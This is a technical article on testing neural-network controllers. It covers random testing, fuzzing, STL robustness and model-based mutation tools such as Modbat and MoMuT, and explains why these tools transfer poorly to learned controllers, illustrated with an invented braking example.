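# Random and mutation-based testing of neural-network-controlled systems: why it struggles, and which seeds and operators fit

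## What a test of a neural-network-controlled system consists of

Random testing and mutation-based testing are two long-established ways of producing tests automatically. A random generator draws each test afresh from a range of possible inputs. A mutation-based generator makes small changes to something that already exists, usually an input or a model of the system. Engineers built both for ordinary programs and for systems they could draw as a state machine, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. Testing a system that takes its control actions from a trained neural network is different, and how much of the older methods still works on it is debatable.

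A neural network controller reads the state of a physical or simulated system, called the plant, and outputs the next control action, such as a steering angle, a thruster to fire or a brake pressure. Many of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its network to collect more reward over time. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each state is called its policy. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on testing such agents, lists vehicle parking, vision-based driving and humanoid robots among their uses.

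### The closed loop

The controller and plant run together in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes the next sensor reading. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a spaceship landing on a planet. At every step, the controller receives the ship's position, angle and angular velocity, and whether its legs touch the ground. It then fires the main engine, fires the left or right thruster, or does nothing. A badly timed burn changes where the ship is at the next step, and the controller has to act from there.

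An image classifier has no such loop. The tester supplies one picture at a time and compares the classifier's label with the correct one. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines an error as a deviation between the model's output and the expected result for a given input. A tester can treat a steering network the same way, feeding it road images one by one and comparing each steering angle with the correct one.

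*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared image-by-image and closed-loop tests of three publicly available steering networks in 90 simulated driving scenarios. A network passed the image-by-image test if its average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two results differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the image-by-image test but failed the closed-loop test. In one scenario, the error stayed under 1 degree on every image, yet small errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 m off centre. The networks were poor drivers (each failed at least 72 of the 90 closed-loop scenarios), so the image-by-image test had an unusually large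 number of failures to miss, but this is unlikely to fully explain why almost all the disagreements went in the same direction.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also found only a weak link between offline error and closed-loop failure. It ranked disturbances for a camera-based driving model by the offline error they caused and by the failure rate in closed-loop driving, and no disturbance was in the top five of both rankings.

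The system can also recover from errors. *MoDitector* (2025) describes an experiment that added random noise to the output of single modules in a driving system, such as perception or planning. Moderate noise made the whole system fail in at most 17% of cases. Because a large error at one step may not cause a failure, and small errors over many steps may cause one, the tester has to run the controller from a given start to find out whether it is safe from there.

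### One test, on an invented example

In an invented example, a small neural network acts as a car's braking controller. Ten times a second, it receives the distance to an obstacle ahead and the car's speed, and outputs a brake pressure. The car must stay at least 1 m from the obstacle. The plant is the car, including its brakes and tyres, and the road under it.

A test is an initial state for one run, such as a distance of 40 m and a speed of 15 m/s. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) describe the general procedure. The tester sets the environment to the initial state, lets the model act step by step until the run ends, and passes the outcome to an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether the run is a failure.

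If the obstacle is a lorry that speeds up and slows down, the test must specify the lorry's speed over time as well as the starting state. A signal like that has a value at every instant, so testers usually describe it by a few control points and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a standard benchmark in which seven points describe a car's throttle and three describe its brake over 50 seconds, so each test is a list of ten numbers.

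The result of a test can also depend on chance. If the simulator adds random noise to the distance sensor, the same initial state can lead to a pass in one run and a failure in another. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a test as a pair, $x = (s_0, \text{key})$, where $s_0$ is the initial state and the key fixes every pseudo-random choice the simulator makes. If the controller always gives the same action in the same state, this pair determines the whole run.

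Some initial states make a test that no controller could pass, such as one that puts the car 5 m from the obstacle at 30 m/s. Betten and colleagues call such a test unsolvable and point out that it gives no information about the quality of the policy. They accept a test only if at least one policy out of a set has passed it. *MDPFuzz* (2021), which introduced a fuzzer of the same name for policies, instead restricts changes to the initial state so that the state stays realistic and solvable.

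### Oracles, and a number for how close a run came to failing

The simplest oracle returns pass or fail. In Mazouni and colleagues' experiments, a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart fails if the pole leans too far or the cart leaves its permitted range. A simulated taxi fails if it collides or attempts an invalid action, such as dropping off a passenger when it has none.

Even when nobody can say exactly what the right behaviour is, a tester may still know how two runs should relate. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that stops in time for an obstacle 40 m away should also stop in time for one 50 m away. Testing against such relations is called metamorphic testing. Gross and colleagues note that the relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A controller that hits the obstacle in both runs still satisfies the relation in this example.

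Pass or fail is a thin result, though. A car that stops 3.2 m short of the obstacle and a car that stops 1.01 m short both pass, and a tester looking for failures would much rather continue from the near miss. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time, supplies the missing information. In STL the braking requirement, applied to the first 20 seconds, reads

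$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}\,(d \ge 1),$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres and $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means "at every moment in the interval". STL assigns each run a robustness, which is the margin by which the run meets the requirement. For the single condition $d \ge 1$ at time $t$, the margin is $d(t) - 1$. For "always", the worst moment counts:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20} \big(d(t) - 1\big).$$

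A run with a closest approach of 3.2 m therefore has robustness 2.2. A run that comes within 0.4 m has robustness −0.6, and the negative sign marks a violation. (In machine learning, "robustness" often means stability under small changes to the input. Here it always means the STL margin.)

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues set out rules for computing the robustness of a requirement built from simpler ones. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "eventually" takes the largest margin over time, and "always" takes the smallest. Suppose the car must also slow to 0.1 m/s or less at some point in the 20 seconds. A car that stops completely meets that condition by 0.1. If it also kept 3.2 m away, a margin of 2.2, the combined robustness is still 0.1, so the result doesn't reflect the extra distance. Taking the smaller margin also means comparing metres with metres per second,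 so the result depends on the units the tester picked.

Whether a test passes depends on the time window as well as the threshold. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car's speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. With one throttle pattern, the speed peaks at 119.6 inside the window and exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, so the test passes with a robustness of 0.42. Full throttle throughout brings the speed to 120.2 at the twentieth second, and the test fails with a robustness of −0.21.

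Once each run has a value $\rho$, testers can search for failures by minimising it. This search, called falsification, varies the initial state $x_0$ and the input signal $u$ to make $\rho$ as small as possible, and stops when $\rho$ drops below zero. Nested min and max operations give the function kinks and many local minima, which make it hard to minimise numerically, so most tools try inputs and compare results without computing gradients. A search that finds no failure does not prove the controller safe.

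### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is automated testing that repeatedly makes new tests out of old ones. On the braking controller, with the numbers again invented, one round goes like this:

1. Pick a seed, a starting test from the pool: 40 m and 15 m/s, robustness 2.2.
2. Mutate it: raise the speed to 16 m/s.
3. Run the closed loop from the new start. The closest approach is 2.1 m.
4. Judge the run. The robustness is 1.1, so the car passes.
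5. Keep or discard. The new test came closer to failure than its parent, so it joins the pool and may serve as a seed later.

Suppose the next round picks the new test and moves the start back to 45 m. The robustness rises to 3.0, and the fuzzer discards the result. Another round raises the speed to 17 m/s. The car now comes within 0.4 m, the robustness is −0.6, and the tester has found a failure. Random testing would have drawn each of these starts independently, without using the near miss to choose later ones.

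Real fuzzers differ mostly in how they pick tests to mutate and which mutated tests they keep. MDPFuzz, as Mazouni and colleagues describe it, fills its pool with randomly sampled initial states and gives each one a sensitivity, which is the change in total reward when the state shifts by a small random amount. The more sensitive a state, the more often the fuzzer picks it. A mutated test that causes a failure goes into the list of results. One that passes enters the pool if it earned less reward than its parent, or if the states along its run are unlike those of earlier runs. MDPFuzz uses reward as the braking example used robustness. The check for unfamiliar states is a form of coverage, a general term for measures of how much of a program, network or state space a set of tests has exercised.

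All of this assumes that the tester has time for many rounds. A fuzzer for ordinary programs may execute hundreds of inputs per second. For a learned controller, a single simulator run can take up to tens of seconds according to *DreamTest*, and some of the driving scenarios of Ul Haq and colleagues took 20 to 30 minutes. Mazouni and colleagues allowed each method 5,000 tests, which at 30 seconds each would take almost 42 hours per method. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues conclude that a search over such systems has to get much more out of each run than a software fuzzer does.

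### Two kinds of seed and three kinds of mutation

The literature uses "seed" and "mutation" for several unrelated things, sometimes within one paper. The table separates these meanings using the braking example. It refers to a timed automaton, which is a state machine with clocks.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A starting test from which the fuzzer makes others | 40 m and 15 m/s |
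| Random-number seed | The number that starts a random generator | The number 7, which fixes the sensor noise in a run |
| Input mutation | A change to a test that yields a new test | 15 m/s becomes 16 m/s |
| Model mutation | A deliberate fault in a state machine or timed automaton, from which the tester derives a test that exposes it | The model has the brakes respond within 0.2 s; the tester changes this to 0.5 s and looks for a test that tells the two versions apart |
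| Controller mutant | A faulty version of the network, made to see whether a set of tests notices it | The tester sets some of the network's weights to zero and reruns the tests |

In software fuzzing, "seed" has long had the first meaning. The survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) defines a seed as an input that the fuzzer modifies to generate test cases. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) calls the seeds that the user supplies "initial seeds", because the fuzzer also saves promising test cases as further seeds.

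Experiments on learned controllers also need random-number seeds, and the choice of seed can change what the tests can find. Mazouni and colleagues repeated most of their experiments with five seeds to see how much the results depended on chance. They also fixed the seed inside a moon-landing simulator to make every run repeatable. Every test therefore used the same landscape and varied only the initial push on the spacecraft, so the tests would have missed a policy that crashes only on other terrain.

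"Mutant" is the more confusing term. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) uses it for the test inputs that the fuzzer generates. In classical mutation testing, a mutant is a faulty copy of the program under test, and the tester counts how many of these copies the existing tests catch. "Mutation operators" can therefore apply to the test, a model of the system or the controller itself, and a problem with mutating one of these may not affect the others.

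Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2023) claim in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* that random and mutation-based test generators do not apply to learned systems. Experiments can test whether these generators fail on learned controllers and what fits better.

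## How test generators for state machines and timed automata work

Zheng and colleagues rule out random and mutation-based generators, referring to two tools, Modbat and MoMuT. Modbat tests event-driven software, and MoMuT works from timed automata and from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software designs. Both do model-based testing: an engineer writes an abstract model of how the system should behave, and a program derives tests from it. Modbat chooses a path through the model using random numbers, while MoMuT deliberately adds faults to the model. Neither tool has to alter the system under test or examine its internals.

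### Modbat: a random walk through a state machine

*Modbat* (Artho, Biere and colleagues, 2013) is a tool for testing software such as databases and network libraries, where an operation may fail or finish only partly. The model is an extended finite-state machine, which has named states, variables, conditions that decide whether a transition is available, and updates that change the variables. The tester writes the model in a small language built on Scala, a programming language that works with Java. Each transition has a start state, an end state and code to run during the transition, as in `"zero" -> "one" := { counter.inc }`.

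That line comes from the paper's example, a counter with three operations. `inc` adds 1, `inc2` adds 2, and `toggleSwitch` flips a switch that starts in the on position. While the switch is off, `inc` does nothing. The model has five transitions:

| From | To | Code that Modbat runs |
|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | `toggleSwitch` |
| zero | one | `inc` |
| one | two | `inc` |
| zero | two | `inc2` |
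| two | end | check that the counter's value is 2 |

A test begins in the first state the tester declared. Modbat randomly picks a transition that leaves the current state and whose preconditions hold, runs its code on the real counter and moves the model to the transition's end state. After the test, Modbat resets the model and the counter and starts again. A test fails if it violates a property such as the check in the last row.

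The sequence `toggleSwitch`, `inc`, `inc` brings the model to "two" but leaves the real counter at 0, so the check fails. If all available transitions are equally likely (the paper specifies only that the search is random), one walk in eight ends this way. Artho and colleagues deliberately left the switch's state out of the model because a more abstract model is smaller, but one model state may then represent several system states. The failure shows that the model and the code don't match, and the tester still has to work out which is wrong.

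The modelling language can describe systems that don't always respond in the same way. `maybe` runs a piece of code with a probability of 0.5 unless the tester sets another value, so a model can simulate a fault that would otherwise be too rare to observe. `nextIf` makes the next state depend on what the system returned. For example, if a server checks for a connection and none is ready, the model stays in its "accepting" state, and a later step can try again.

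All of Modbat's own choices come from pseudo-random numbers, so the random-number seed determines them. Modbat uses two generators. The main one advances one step after each test and only supplies a new seed for the second, which produces the numbers used within the next test. An extra random choice in the twelfth test therefore doesn't affect the thirteenth test's seed, whereas with a single generator it would shift all the numbers after it and change every later test. This lets the tester make a small change to the model and still compare results. It also lets several machines share a long series of tests.

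When a test fails, Modbat writes its steps to a file. The tester can replay the whole test from its seed, or part of it from the recorded numbers. Replay does not cover test data from third-party generators, because Modbat doesn't record their choices.

Artho and colleagues first tried Modbat on Lingeling, a prize-winning SAT solver, which is a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Their model had 12 states and 18 transitions. They made 373 faulty versions of the solver by deleting random lines or inserting statements that abort the program, and ran the tests on each version with a limit of 100 seconds per test. Modbat found 60% of the faults, compared with 55% for an earlier model written by hand in C. An inserted abort crashes the solver as soon as a test reaches it, so the 60% probably depends on how much of the code the tests reached as much as on how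 well they checked the solver's answers.

The second trial revealed two previously unknown defects in the group's own version of `java.nio`, a Java library for network connections. In one, the library raised the wrong exception when a program tried to finish a connection it had already closed. In the other, a program could still read spurious data after the end of the transmission. Better modelling exposed both defects, which more random walks through the older models might never have found. The group found the first when a new shorthand made it easy to include calls that follow a closed connection, which its earlier models had left out. It had missed the second because its original check on received data was too weak.

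On these library models, the random walk covered every state and transition in fewer than 1,000 tests, but it soon began to repeat paths. Between 13.7% and 21.3% of the paths were unique after 1,000 tests, and between 1.6% and 7.0% after 100,000. The Lingeling tests, which ran to hundreds of transitions each, produced 99.98% unique paths. Repetition matters little when tests run quickly, and Modbat ran about 3,000 a second on models without external communication, but it would matter a great deal if each test were a simulator run taking tens of seconds.

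Later work used Modbat on the same kind of software. *Model-based testing of stateful APIs with Modbat*, by Artho, Seidl and colleagues, reports a confirmed defect in the then-latest version of Java. *Model-based API Testing of Apache ZooKeeper* describes using Modbat to run concurrent client sessions against ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems. Until then, developers had tested ZooKeeper mostly with a few hundred automated unit tests.

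### Adding time to the model

Modbat's states and transitions describe the order of events, with no built-in notion of how long anything takes. A timed automaton adds clocks. Aichernig, Lorber and Ničković (2013), in *Model-based Mutation Testing with Timed Automata*, define one as a tuple $(Q, \hat{q}, \Sigma_I, \Sigma_O, C, I, \Delta)$, with these parts:

- $Q$ is a finite set of locations, and $\hat{q}$ is the one where every run starts.
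- $\Sigma_I$ holds the input actions, which the tester sends, and $\Sigma_O$ the output actions, which the system produces.
- $C$ is a set of clocks. They start at zero and all advance at the same rate.
- $I$ gives the invariants. An invariant is an upper bound on a clock, such as $c \le 2$, and the automaton may stay in a location only while the location's invariant holds.
- $\Delta$ is the set of transitions $(q, a, g, \rho, q')$. Each leads from $q$ to $q'$ on action $a$, is available only when the guard $g$ holds, and resets the clocks in $\rho$ to zero.

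The automaton's state is its location together with the values of its clocks. The state changes either when time passes, which advances every clock by the same amount, or when the automaton takes a transition, which is instantaneous.

A simple model of the braking controller from the invented example needs three locations and one clock, $c$. By convention, input names end in a question mark and output names end in an exclamation mark.

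| From | Action | Guard | Reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | obstacle? | none | $c$ | Alert |
| Alert (invariant $c \le 2$) | brake! | none | none | Braking |
| Braking | release! | $c \ge 5$ | none | Idle |

The car must brake within 2 seconds after the obstacle appears and must not release the brake until at least 5 seconds after it appears. The first requirement is an invariant, $c \le 2$, which prevents time from running past $c = 2$ in Alert, so the controller has to brake by then. If $c \le 2$ were only a guard on the brake transition, the model would forbid late braking but would let the controller wait in Alert forever.

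### How MoMuT mutates the model

MoMuT is a family of test generators from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) and Graz University of Technology. AIT's 2013 overview, *MoMuT*, lists versions for UML, timed automata and SCADE, a data-flow modelling language. All three use model mutation. They introduce a fault into the model, then search for a sequence of inputs and outputs that would expose any system built to the faulty model instead of the original.

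Aichernig, Lorber and Ničković published the method for timed automata in 2013 as *Time for Mutants*, and their technical report from January of that year describes a working implementation. The implementation has no name there, but the method is the same model mutation and the authors come from the same two institutions. Their nine mutation operators imitate common modelling errors. Each mutant contains one change:

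| Operator | What it does | On the braking model |
|---|---|---|
| Change action | Replaces an action with a different output | The controller sends "release" from Alert, where it should send "brake" |
| Change target | Sends a transition to another location | "Brake" leads to Idle |
| Change source | Starts a transition from another location | "Release" is available in Alert |
| Self loop | Returns a transition to where it started | After "brake", the controller is still in Alert |
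| Change guard | Replaces the comparison sign | $c \ge 5$ becomes $c \le 5$ |
| Negate guard | Reverses the whole guard | $c \ge 5$ becomes $c < 5$ |
| Change invariant | Doubles a bound | $c \le 2$ becomes $c \le 4$ |
| Sink location | Sends a transition to a new location that accepts every input and produces no output | After "obstacle", the controller never brakes |
| Invert reset | Adds or removes one clock reset | "Obstacle" no longer resets $c$ |

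The number of mutants grows quickly with the size of the model. Changing targets alone gives $|\Delta|(|Q| - 1)$ mutants, because each transition can be redirected to any location except the correct one. By the paper's formulas, the braking model has 30 mutants with only three transitions. This total doesn't count self-loop mutants separately, because they are already among the changed targets.

### When does a mutant differ from the original?

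Some mutations change nothing that a tester could observe. To tell which ones matter, the method uses a conformance relation called timed input-output conformance, or tioco. It compares what two automata can do after the same history. For an automaton $A$ and a timed trace $\sigma$, which is a sequence of delays and actions, "$A$ after $\sigma$" is the set of states that $A$ can be in once $\sigma$ has happened. For a set of states, $\text{out}$ gives every output that could come next, together with every length of time that could pass without any action. An implementation $A_I$ conforms to a specification $A_S$ if

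$$\forall \sigma \in L(A_S): \quad \text{out}(A_I \text{ after } \sigma) \subseteq \text{out}(A_S \text{ after } \sigma),$$

where $L(A_S)$ is the set of traces that the specification allows. In words, after any permitted history, the implementation may do only what the specification could also do. It may do less. A controller that always brakes after exactly 1 second conforms to the braking model.

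Because $\text{out}$ includes delays, a late output violates conformance just as a wrong output does. For example, a mutant might raise the bound in Alert from 2 to 3 seconds, a smaller change than the paper's doubling operator would make. After "obstacle", the original permits delays of up to 2 seconds and the mutant up to 3. The mutant does not conform because it permits a delay of 2.5 seconds, which the original does not.

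The definition covers only histories that the specification allows. The braking model has no transition for a second "obstacle" in Alert, so any controller behaviour after one is acceptable. Aichernig and colleagues handle such cases by "demonic completion", which sends every unspecified input to an extra location where any behaviour is legal. Conformance is then the same as language inclusion, which means that every trace of the implementation must also be a trace of the completed specification. An algorithm can always decide whether this holds if the specification is deterministic.

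The tool can compute this relation because a mutant takes the place of the implementation, and the tool has the mutant's full model. It can therefore compare the mutant with the original model before running any test on the real system. In ordinary model-based testing, nobody can compute the relation, because the implementation is a black box.

### How a solver finds the distinguishing trace

Aichernig and colleagues turn the comparison into a formula for Z3, an SMT solver. Such a solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that none exist. The formula has variables for the location, the action, the delay and the clock values at each step, up to a bound of $k$ steps. For a mutant $M$ and an original model $A$, it has this form for some $i$ between 1 and $k$:

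$$\text{init}_M \wedge \text{init}_A \wedge \text{path}_M^{1,i} \wedge \text{path}_A^{1,i-1} \wedge \neg\,\text{path}_A^{i,i}.$$

Any solution is a trace that both automata can follow from their initial states until the last step, which only the mutant can take.

Two steps are enough for the braking mutant. In the first, "obstacle" follows a delay $d_1$ and resets the clock. In the second, "brake" follows a delay $d_2$. The mutant's invariant requires $d_2 \le 3$, and the negated part of the formula requires $d_2 > 2$. The solver could return any value that satisfies both, such as 2.5.

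The tool then builds a test from that trace, using the original model to decide the verdicts. The tester sends "obstacle" and waits. The controller passes if the brake signal arrives within 2 seconds and fails if it arrives at 2.5 seconds. It also fails if it sends an output that the original model does not allow at that point, such as "release".

Longer tests can also be inconclusive if the system produces a permitted output other than the one the test needed and the run no longer leads to the mutated step. A real system would hardly ever produce an output at the exact time in the solver's answer, so the test keeps the order of events but treats their times as ranges. It accepts an expected output at any time the original model permits, and uses the observed times to calculate when to send the next input.

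A deterministic system that implements the mutant should fail the resulting test. A set of such tests can therefore show that particular faults are absent, which a random walk is not guaranteed to do. The tests can rule out only the faults that the operators produced, and Aichernig and colleagues expect testers to combine the method with others, such as random generation.

### The car alarm experiment

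To try the method, Aichernig and colleagues modelled a car alarm from requirements that Ford supplied. The system arms itself 20 seconds after the driver locks the car and closes everything. If someone then opens a door without authorisation, the alarm sounds for 30 seconds and the hazard lights flash for 5 minutes. Unlocking the car from outside turns everything off.

The operators produced 1,099 mutants of this model. With the bound set at 20 steps, the solver found a distinguishing trace for 628 of them, and each trace became a test. It found none for the other 471 (43%). The whole process took 62.3 minutes.

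The authors then needed faulty alarms to run the tests on. They took an existing Java implementation and used a program called µJava to make 72 small changes to its code, one at a time. After removing the versions that behaved like the original or like one another, they had 38 distinct faulty alarms. The 628 tests together caught all 38, but the operators differed widely:

| Operator | Mutants | Tests | Faulty alarms caught |
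|---|---|---|---|
| Change target | 375 | 267 | 94.7% |
| Change source | 375 | 165 | 92.1% |
| Sink location | 25 | 25 | 89.5% |
| Change action | 139 | 139 | 71% |
| Change invariant | 11 | 11 | 60.5% |
| Change guard | 24 | 6 | 57.9% |
| Invert reset | 125 | 12 | 57.9% |
| Negate guard | 25 | 3 | 47.4% |

The operators that change guards, invariants and resets scored lower than the others on the list and produced few tests, even though timing distinguishes timed automata from ordinary state machines. The three tests from negated guards still caught almost half of the faulty alarms, so a low score here does not mean that the individual tests were poor.

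Most of the useful tests from changed targets came from self loops, so the authors repeated the experiment with only self loops and sink locations. This produced 50 mutants and 50 tests in 56 seconds, and the tests again caught all 38 faulty alarms. That is a large reduction, but the authors chose these two operators after seeing which worked on the same 38 faults, so the result may not carry over to another system.

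The setting also made testing easier, because the Java alarm simulates time with a function that advances it by one tick, which gives the tester full control of the clock. The test driver did not yet fully support physical systems, where signals between the driver and the system take time and the model would have to include those delays. The driver waited at most 400 time units for an output. If none came, it recorded an inconclusive result rather than a failure, unless the test was at its last step and the model set no time limit there, in which case it recorded a pass.

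Mutants that yield no test also take time, because the solver has to search up to the bound before stopping. On one such mutant, the straightforward encoding took 279.5 seconds at 20 steps. An incremental version, which solves the problem for a short trace first and extends it only when it finds no answer, took 1.0 second. In *Static detection of equivalent mutants in real-time model-based mutation testing*, Basile, ter Beek and colleagues (2022) try to avoid such searches by recognising mutants that match the original beforehand.

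The UML version has had more contact with industry. In *Killing strategies for model-based mutation testing*, Aichernig, Brandl and colleagues derive tests from UML state machines for two cases based on industrial use. In a later tool paper, *MoMuT::UML* (2015), the same group describes the method as powerful but computationally demanding. Modelling can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Burghard (2018) reports that AVL, which makes automotive measurement devices, found that the approach worked, but its test engineers rejected it because the UML modelling tool was too hard to use. In his thesis, he proposes a simpler textual language for them to describe the devices' state machines.

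### UPPAAL and related tools

Many generators for timed systems rely on UPPAAL, a tool for drawing timed automata and checking their properties. Model checkers such as UPPAAL explore the states a model can reach. If a tester asks whether the model can reach a certain location, the checker can return a trace that leads there, and that trace can serve as a test. The car alarm tool reads and stores its models in UPPAAL's file format but uses Z3 for the search. In *Conformance Testing in UPPAAL*, Njor, Lorber and colleagues keep the search inside UPPAAL by transforming the model, a step they call "diabolic completion". In *Effortless Fault Localisation*, Gundersen, Lorber and colleagues (2018) add mutation-based testing to Ecdar, a related model checker, so that an engineer can draw, verify and test a system in one program. The tester supplies only the model and the system under test.

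### What the tools take for granted

All these generators represent behaviour as a series of separate, named actions. The clocks in a timed automaton advance continuously, but the system's only visible responses are outputs from a fixed list, such as "brake", each occurring at a single moment. A brake pressure that rises and falls ten times a second can be represented this way only after someone decides which pressures count as braking.

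The list of actions, called the alphabet, also has to be short. The solver's formula represents each action by a whole number from 1 to $|\Sigma|$, so the alphabet must be finite, and several operators produce more mutants as it grows. The car alarm accepts four inputs (open, close, lock and unlock), and its mutant counts imply six outputs, 16 locations and 25 transitions under the paper's formulas. Modbat's model of the Lingeling solver was of a similar size, although Lingeling itself is a highly complex program.

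The tester then needs a concrete input for each abstract action. For ordinary software this takes little work, since "inc" in Modbat's counter model is a call to the function `inc`, and locking the simulated car is also a function call. The braking controller instead receives a distance and a speed, so the tester has to choose values for both to represent the action "obstacle". A controller might brake in time for an obstacle 40 m away but too late for one 25 m away, and the abstract test does not specify which distance to use.

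The test generator also needs a model, which either an engineer writes or a program learns from runs of the system. Artho and colleagues, who design such models, say that making one compact and correct is challenging and takes experience.

Mutation-based tools also depend on the real system's faults resembling those introduced into the model. The car alarm suited this approach because a small edit to one of its functions can leave the program in the wrong state after an event, and a self loop or a changed transition target has much the same effect in the model. A test may still catch a fault that doesn't correspond to a wrong guard, transition, bound or reset, but only by chance.

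## Why these generators do not carry over directly to a neural network

Zheng and colleagues dismiss Modbat and MoMuT in one sentence, writing that the tools rely on random and mutation tests and that "key learning models are not applicable to random seed generation and mutation operators". They report no experiment in which either tool fails on a learned system and don't explain what would go wrong.

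Read literally, the sentence is false. The braking network accepts any distance and any speed, so a tester can create a random seed by drawing two numbers from a range and mutate it by changing one of them. Testers can also mutate the network itself by altering its weights. Zheng and colleagues even propose the same techniques for learned systems. In their plan, a language model generates and mutates seeds for a fuzzer, and a random walk is one of three suggested ways to explore an automaton.

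They more plausibly mean that these tools' specific operations, such as following a transition or changing a guard, have nothing to act on in a trained network. Several difficulties could support this view, but two of them concern fuzzers for ordinary programs and don't affect Modbat or MoMuT.

### No state machine of the learned behaviour

An engineer writing a conventional braking controller might start from a diagram with the states Idle, Alert and Braking. Training a network produces only weights, with no explicit states or guards. Zheng and colleagues add that timed automata, and hybrid automata (which also have continuously changing variables), are not readily available for describing learned behaviour. Without a model, Modbat has no transitions to choose from and MoMuT has nothing to mutate.

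However, neither tool needs a model of the system's inner workings. The time limits in the braking automaton are the same whether the controller is a neural network or a hundred lines of Java. Zheng and colleagues call the approach black-box.

Their earlier work also supports this reply. They gave a language model a Texas traffic handbook and had it translate the rules into short scenario descriptions, each covering the weather, time of day, road, vehicles, pedestrians and correct behaviour. A program then turned the descriptions into scripts for CARLA, a driving simulator. One driving model didn't stop at a stop sign, and another remained stopped after a pedestrian had finished crossing. Developers acknowledged some of the violations as bugs. The work shows that a tester can derive useful tests from the rules of the road without a model of the driver, though it isn't evidence about random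 walks because a language model wrote the scenarios.

The missing state machine is a bigger problem for MoMuT than for Modbat, because MoMuT relies on its mutations resembling real faults. A neural network contains no comparison sign that a programmer could get wrong, and there is no particular reason to expect MoMuT's nine operators to produce mutations that resemble the faults left by training.

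### One abstract input covers a range of concrete ones

The abstract input "obstacle" leaves the distance and speed open, and a network may fail for only a few combinations of them. Suppose the tester is interested in distances from 60 to 100 m and speeds from 10 to 25 m/s. The network brakes in time everywhere except when the obstacle is 70 to 72 m away and the car is travelling at 20.0 to 20.3 m/s. In that region it waits 3 seconds. The faulty region makes up

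$$\frac{2}{40} \times \frac{0.3}{15} = 0.001$$

of the range, or one test in a thousand.

If the tester always represents "obstacle" by 80 m and 15 m/s, Modbat can walk through the model indefinitely without finding the fault. A single walk through "obstacle", "brake" and "release" covers every state and transition, so the testing would look complete by the usual measures after one test.

MoMuT has the same problem. At 80 m and 15 m/s, the network passes the test that MoMuT derives from the mutant with the 3-second limit. MoMuT's guarantee is to expose a deterministic system that implements the mutant, but such a system would be late for every obstacle, and this network is late for only a small fraction of them.

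The tester can improve both tools by drawing a new distance and speed for each test. The probability that $N$ independent tests include at least one from the faulty region is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N,$$

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 tests. At the highest speed that Artho and colleagues reported for Modbat, that would take about a second. With simulator runs of 30 seconds each, it would take 25 hours.

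The number of random tests needed to find a fault can rise steeply when each test contains more numbers. Suppose a test consists of ten numbers, as in the throttle-and-brake benchmark described earlier, and a fault appears only when each number falls in a particular tenth of its range. Random testing would then find the fault once in 10 billion attempts on average. If only two of the ten numbers matter, it would find the fault once in a hundred. The number of inputs alone therefore doesn't determine whether random testing is practical.

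Both conventional programs and neural networks can have faults that random testing could easily miss, but a program's code can show a tester which cases remain untested. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef, one of about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit values. The program contains a line comparing the input with 0xdeadbeef, so a tester can see that no test has yet gone past it. The paper also reports that a steering network correctly turned left for one road image but turned right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version. The network has no equivalent line to show that the darker image was untested.

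### The same code runs on every input

A braking network with one hidden layer might compute its brake pressure $p$ as

$$h = \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1), \qquad p = W_2 h + b_2,$$

where $x$ contains the distance and speed, $h$ is a list of intermediate values, and training has fixed the numbers in $W_1$, $b_1$, $W_2$ and $b_2$. The program multiplies, adds, replaces negative values with zero, then multiplies and adds again. It performs these steps in the same order for an obstacle at 71 m as for one at 80 m. The fault at 71 m comes from the values of the weights, and no line of code corresponds to it.

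The usual measures of how much of a program the tests have exercised are of little use for a neural network. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests have executed, and branch coverage is the share of possible if-statement outcomes that they have triggered. For most of the deep-learning systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage.

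*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that matrix-multiplication software may contain many branches, but that many of these depend on the size of the matrices. The network's architecture fixes that size, so different inputs mostly take the same branches. *CoCoFuzzing* (2021), which concerns networks that process source code, gives the same reason why traditional fuzzing frameworks cannot be applied directly.

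A fuzzer like AFL, a popular tool for ordinary programs, keeps a mutated input only if it reaches new code. On the braking network, the first seed already reaches all the code, so AFL discards every mutated input, even if the car stopped only 1.01 m from the obstacle. It keeps returning to its original seeds and cannot build on a near miss.

A driving system also includes ordinary code, for example to convert sensor data or trigger an emergency stop. Coverage is still informative for that code, but 100% coverage does not show that the tests have exercised the network's decisions.

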